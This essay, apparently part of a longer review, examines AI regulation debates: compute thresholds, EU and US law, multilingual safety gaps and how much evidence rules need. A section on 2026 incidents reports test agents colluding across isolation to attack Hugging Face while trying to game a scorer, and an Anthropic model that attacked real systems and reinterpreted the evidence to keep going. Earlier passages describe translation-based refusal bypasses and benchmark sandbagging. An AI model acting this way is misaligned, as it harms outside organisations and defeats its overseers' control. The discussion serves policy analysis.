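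A percentile threshold always selects some models, however safe or dangerous they are. If a hundred models came out in a year, regulators would scrutinize five to ten of them even if none were dangerous, and would miss at least thirty if forty were. Hooker sees the guaranteed number as an advantage because it would give new government safety institutes regular practice, and she cites the EU's poverty line, set at 60% of median income, as a precedent. But that line is meant to measure people's position relative to others, and a model that can help an attacker can still do so when ten better ones exist. The proposal makes more sense in terms of marginal risk, since a model well behind others that anyone can download adds little to what an attacker can already do.

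The number of models selected would also depend on which ones regulators ranked. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, and considered 156 of them notable. The top 5% would be 16 models from the full list but 8 from the notable ones.

Benchmarks are also easier to game than compute. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny could have its model do badly on the test and then sell it at full strength, whereas cutting compute usually weakens the product. Casper and colleagues also cite research showing that many safety benchmarks mostly reflect general capability. Benchmark scores can't give regulators advance notice either, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

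Erben and colleagues suggest a moving threshold that avoids this last problem, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. By Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates, the largest was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates would have exceeded the resulting threshold of 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But one company's enormous run could raise the threshold enough to exempt most of its rivals, so Erben and colleagues also suggest tying the threshold to the overall trend in compute.

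Cohere's suggestion to use several criteria is stronger. The setting in which people use a model and the number of people it affects are more closely related to actual harm than compute is, but regulators often can't know either before release. These criteria therefore work better as a second stage after a compute threshold than as a replacement for it. Heim and Koessler themselves suggest combining compute with capability tests or with the number of users.

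### The law since 2024

President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025, which also ended its separate threshold for biological models. The EU's rules remain in force. Developers of new general-purpose models have had duties under them since August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including by demanding access to models and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

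One of Cohere's objections in 2024 was that few existing models reached the thresholds, so the rules didn't address the harms of models already in use. The claim that few models qualified was already doubtful for the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that had probably reached it, plus 22 that it couldn't rule out. At least ten of the 33, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, came out before Cohere published its primer, although developers had rarely disclosed how much training compute they used. None of the 33 was Cohere's. The threshold therefore seems not to have covered Cohere's models, whereas the broader criteria the company proposed might have, which makes it harder to dismiss the primer as self-interested.

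The complaint was right about the American threshold, which no known model had reached in 2024. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first known model to reach it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of about 10 to 80.

Critics of the EU threshold now tend to worry that it covers too many models. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of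 models were expected to pass the threshold within months. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

There is also a case for lowering the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose efficient methods may help other developers use less compute. The Commission would have to lower the threshold as methods improve if it wants to keep covering models with a given level of capability, but raise it if it wants to keep the number of covered models manageable.

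Some American states have eased the burden on small developers by adding a revenue test to the compute threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have passed laws that also combine compute with revenue and take effect at the start of 2027. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which settles one of the ambiguities Cohere complained about. The revenue test will protect small companies even when 10²⁶ FLOP becomes affordable, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is, so a small company with a dangerous model would escape the heaviest duties.

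## What should regulators do first, and how much evidence should they wait for?

Regulators can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but they still have to decide which harms to look for. Cohere's primer emphasises harms that people have already seen, including biased or toxic output, misinformation, and confabulation (presenting invented facts as true). Models far below any threshold can cause all of these. Cohere therefore wants regulators to consider where people use a model, and points out that the EU's AI Act already treats some systems as high-risk because of their use, however little compute went into them.

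Cohere takes the same approach to its own products. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025), a company document rather than Peppin's own work, rates several possible harms by likelihood and severity. Discrimination by a model that summarises résumés for hiring managers scores high on both. Malware scores high to very high on severity but low on likelihood, because employers control what staff do with company tools. Cohere adds that the ratings would differ for a consumer chatbot.

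Harms that already occur may also fail the tests that Peppin and colleagues set for biological risk. To measure the marginal risk of a model that screens résumés, researchers would have to compare it with human recruiters, who are also biased. Cohere cites research on how models pick up bias from their training data but doesn't make this comparison. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser who called rules against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of such discrimination. A strict standard of proof can therefore delay rules on the harms Cohere puts first as easily as it can delay rules on bioweapons.

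### Safety gaps between languages

Of these priorities, Peppin has written most directly about language. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* recommends that policymakers support new multilingual datasets, transparency, and research.

Because safety training is mostly in English, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply if someone translates the request into a language with little training data. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) cites several studies that demonstrated this and argues that existing tests miss a subtler failure, in which a model accepts a user's dangerous assumption. The tests can also wrongly count garbled grammar as unsafe behaviour in languages that a model handles very poorly.

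Researchers have paid little attention to the problem. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap in safety research between English and other languages, including widely used ones. Three of the five authors worked at Cohere Labs, so the review isn't wholly independent support for the lab's position. But others report similar problems. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) points out that people in poorer countries often mix languages, such as Hindi and English, while developers test their safety filters on very different text.

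Leading AI companies now treat language as part of frontier risk. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, cites emerging evidence that safety can get worse outside English. It isn't clear whether the failures come from the model itself or the separate filters around it, so testers need to check both. This evidence weakens the contrast between present harms and frontier risks. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon in English but helps in another language, better multilingual safety training would address both problems.

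### What counts as a hypothetical risk?

Cohere objects to rules aimed at frontier risk mainly because they could draw safety teams' attention away from these problems. In the primer, Cohere calls the risks such rules would prioritize "hypothetical and un-evidenced".

"Hypothetical" and "un-evidenced" mean different things. A harm is hypothetical if it hasn't happened, and un-evidenced if there is no good reason to expect it. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will collapse under a heavier load has good evidence for a hypothetical harm. If regulators ignored all hypothetical harms, they couldn't act on that calculation until the bridge collapsed.

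The primer doesn't list the risks it refers to, but Cohere's framework gives examples of risks that other developers treat as catastrophic, including nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. Cohere agrees that future risks matter but says that research on them often lacks clear threat models and mature methods, so its own checks focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". As an example of weak research, it says that biorisk studies don't systematically compare language models with the internet, and links to the biorisk review, but three of the four studies in that review made the comparison.

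The framework's rule for releasing models also has a weakness. Cohere considers a model acceptable if tests show no significant regression from earlier versions. A new model that refuses harmful requests as often as the old one would pass, even if it could do far more damage when it fails to refuse.

### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues make the fullest criticism of high standards of proof in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that postponing rules for lack of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing, and that companies have exploited this before. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted doubt and asked for more research. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". A former research head at British American Tobacco later called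 the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

Tobacco is an imperfect comparison. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was resisting strong evidence. The evidence on AI and bioweapons, by contrast, was weak when Peppin and colleagues reviewed it. The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also discuss, is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, which prompted people to look for it.

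A second part of the argument is that regulators depend on technology companies for much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Company researchers also write many of the field's papers, and most computer science professors have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, since an opponent could use the documents in court. Unless the law requires companies to record these dangers, some of the evidence regulators are waiting for will never exist.

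Some dangers are also hard to measure. Researchers can easily count a model's openly racist statements, but they find it much harder to trace subtle associations that affect how it describes people. A record without accidents also proves little. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even if each flight had a 28% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would be about one in twenty.

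Casper and colleagues then distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from *process regulation*, which governs how they do it, for instance by making them document and disclose their work. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Poor evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels supply information.

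They list 15 process measures, including:

- registration of the most advanced models
- risk assessments by developers and by independent outsiders
- incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- court powers to compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'.

By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine of the 15 in full. Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

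Some of these measures take more work than the word "process" suggests. An independent assessment, for example, requires experts whom regulators and companies may already need for other risks. Cohere's argument about displaced work therefore still applies, though less strongly than it does to bans.

### Where the two positions meet

Stephen Casper, the lead author of this criticism, also co-wrote the biorisk review with Peppin. The two works are compatible because the review is mainly about what studies had shown by 2024, while the later essay is about what governments should do when studies show little. Someone can believe that nobody has shown that chatbots make bioweapons much easier to build, and also that developers should have to disclose their own test results.

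The two groups come closest to conflict over mandatory risk assessments. Peppin and colleagues advise against requiring assessments that lack rigour, while Casper and colleagues want governments to require assessments soon. A law could satisfy both by requiring developers to publish their methods along with their results, so that outsiders can identify and criticise weak tests.

Supporters of evidence-based policy can also argue that policy should produce evidence as well as follow it. Governments can encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices to the public, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They can also strengthen defences that would be useful however much AI adds to the risk, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials. On this view, weak evidence about a serious danger is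 a reason to investigate that danger, and its supporters disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about how strict the first rules should be.

Peppin's publications support some of this. The biorisk review calls for better experiments and continual assessment of new models. *The Multilingual Divide* favours transparency, and the threshold primer asks for common standards for counting compute and broader criteria for choosing which models to scrutinise. But neither the review nor the primer proposes incident reporting, whistleblower protection or legal protection for outside researchers. Omitting these measures doesn't mean opposing them, but they would do the most to reveal what companies know.

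### How much evidence is enough?

The amount of evidence a rule needs depends on what the rule costs. Suppose a disaster would cause *H* dollars of damage and has a yearly probability *p*. A rule that costs *C* dollars a year and removes a fraction *r* of the risk is worth having if

p > C / (r × H)

In a hypothetical example, a disaster would cost $100 billion. A reporting rule that costs $10 million a year and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile if the disaster's yearly probability is above 1%. A restriction that costs $10 billion a year and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if that probability is above 20%. The reporting rule removes far less risk, but much weaker evidence would justify it. This calculation leaves out the value of what regulators learn from the reports.

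A sceptic could object that nobody knows *p*. Casper and colleagues quote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (another co-author of the biorisk review) dismiss attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI because there is no past data to check them against. If that is right, regulators can't use the formula to justify an expensive restriction, and opponents can't use it to show that the risk is below 1%. Cost is then the better guide, which favours cheap rules.

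Governments could also commit in advance to how they will respond to certain evidence. For example, they could require stronger safeguards if a laboratory trial found that AI doubled novices' chances of completing key steps. People who disagree about whether that will happen could still agree on the response. But the largest laboratory trial so far was too small to detect a doubling reliably, so a rule that required a statistically significant result would probably not have taken effect even if AI had helped that much. The rule would also need to specify how large the trial must be and what happens if nobody runs it.

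### The break-ins of 2026

Two years after Cohere's primer, AI agents attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit flaws in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and had been looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

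In September Anthropic assessed four incidents involving its own models. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

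After these incidents, autonomous attacks on outside systems are no longer hypothetical. The incidents also show a limit of marginal risk, which is most useful when the attacker is a person. No person had decided to attack these organisations, so without the agents there would have been no attack, and all the damage counts as marginal.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, or how much harm it could do. Both companies were testing hacking skills, and Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards that come with its released models. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. None of this is direct evidence about biological weapons, and someone who thought the evidence for that risk was weak in 2024 need not change their mind because of a computer break-in.

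Regulators who want to wait for evidence should be more troubled by how these facts came out. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this serious. One incident happened in January, but the company found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, apparently accepting the models' statements that they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. For months, a regulator could have searched the public record and found no such cases.

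Outside investigators help, but they face limits too. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information, although METR says no important removals went unmentioned. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, to look for deception and trace misbehaviour to training. Such investigations are close to what Casper and colleagues mean by process regulation, and they would also produce the kind of tested findings that Peppin and colleagues ask for.

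Incident reports may matter even more for companies like Cohere, because many customers run its models on private systems that Cohere can't see into. Its framework lists "excessive agency", or giving a model too much freedom to act, among the risks of deployment, but if something went wrong on one of those systems, only the customer might know.

### Cohere's interests

Cohere has money at stake in these arguments. The Investigative Journalism Foundation reports that the company has spent about $1 million since 2023 lobbying policymakers in Canada, the United States, Europe and Britain. In 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) finalised up to $240 million in support for Cohere's $725 million computing project. In its lobbying that March, Cohere (2025) urged the White House to make AI adoption a centrepiece of its plans, warned against overregulation, and linked to the lab's threshold primer.

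However, much of the lobbying had other aims. Hemmadi's *Cohere is going big in Ottawa as government attempts major AI push* describes the company pressing Canadian ministers and officials to buy its products. In Lobbied Canada's unofficial listing, *Cohere*, the subjects include AI legislation, procurement and funding for computing. These sources show that Cohere wants government business and a say in AI law, but not how much effort went into opposing rules on frontier risk.

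Lighter frontier rules would not necessarily help Cohere either. Its models appear to have been below the EU's threshold, so strict duties above that threshold would have fallen on its larger competitors. Cohere benefited from a restriction on one of those competitors in 2026, when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's latest models. BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* reports that more potential customers then approached Cohere. The company has also accepted some safety commitments, and it announced in July 2025 that it would sign the EU's code of practice (Cohere, 2025). The framework's emphasis on everyday business risks may suit Cohere more than weak frontier rules would, because it presents the risks Cohere already manages for customers as the most important.

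Commercial influence is harder to see in the biorisk review, since most of its authors worked outside the industry. A university post doesn't guarantee independence, as Casper and colleagues' figures on industry money suggest. But Casper's involvement is good evidence that the review's findings weren't simply Cohere's preferences, because few people have argued more forcefully that companies distort the evidence on AI.

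The threshold primer has less protection of this kind because it came from Cohere's lab alone. Outsiders can check its technical claims about compute, but not its warning that frontier rules take safety staff away from work on present harms, because only the companies know how their staff spend their time. If a rule made developers disclose this, Cohere could try to prove its claim.
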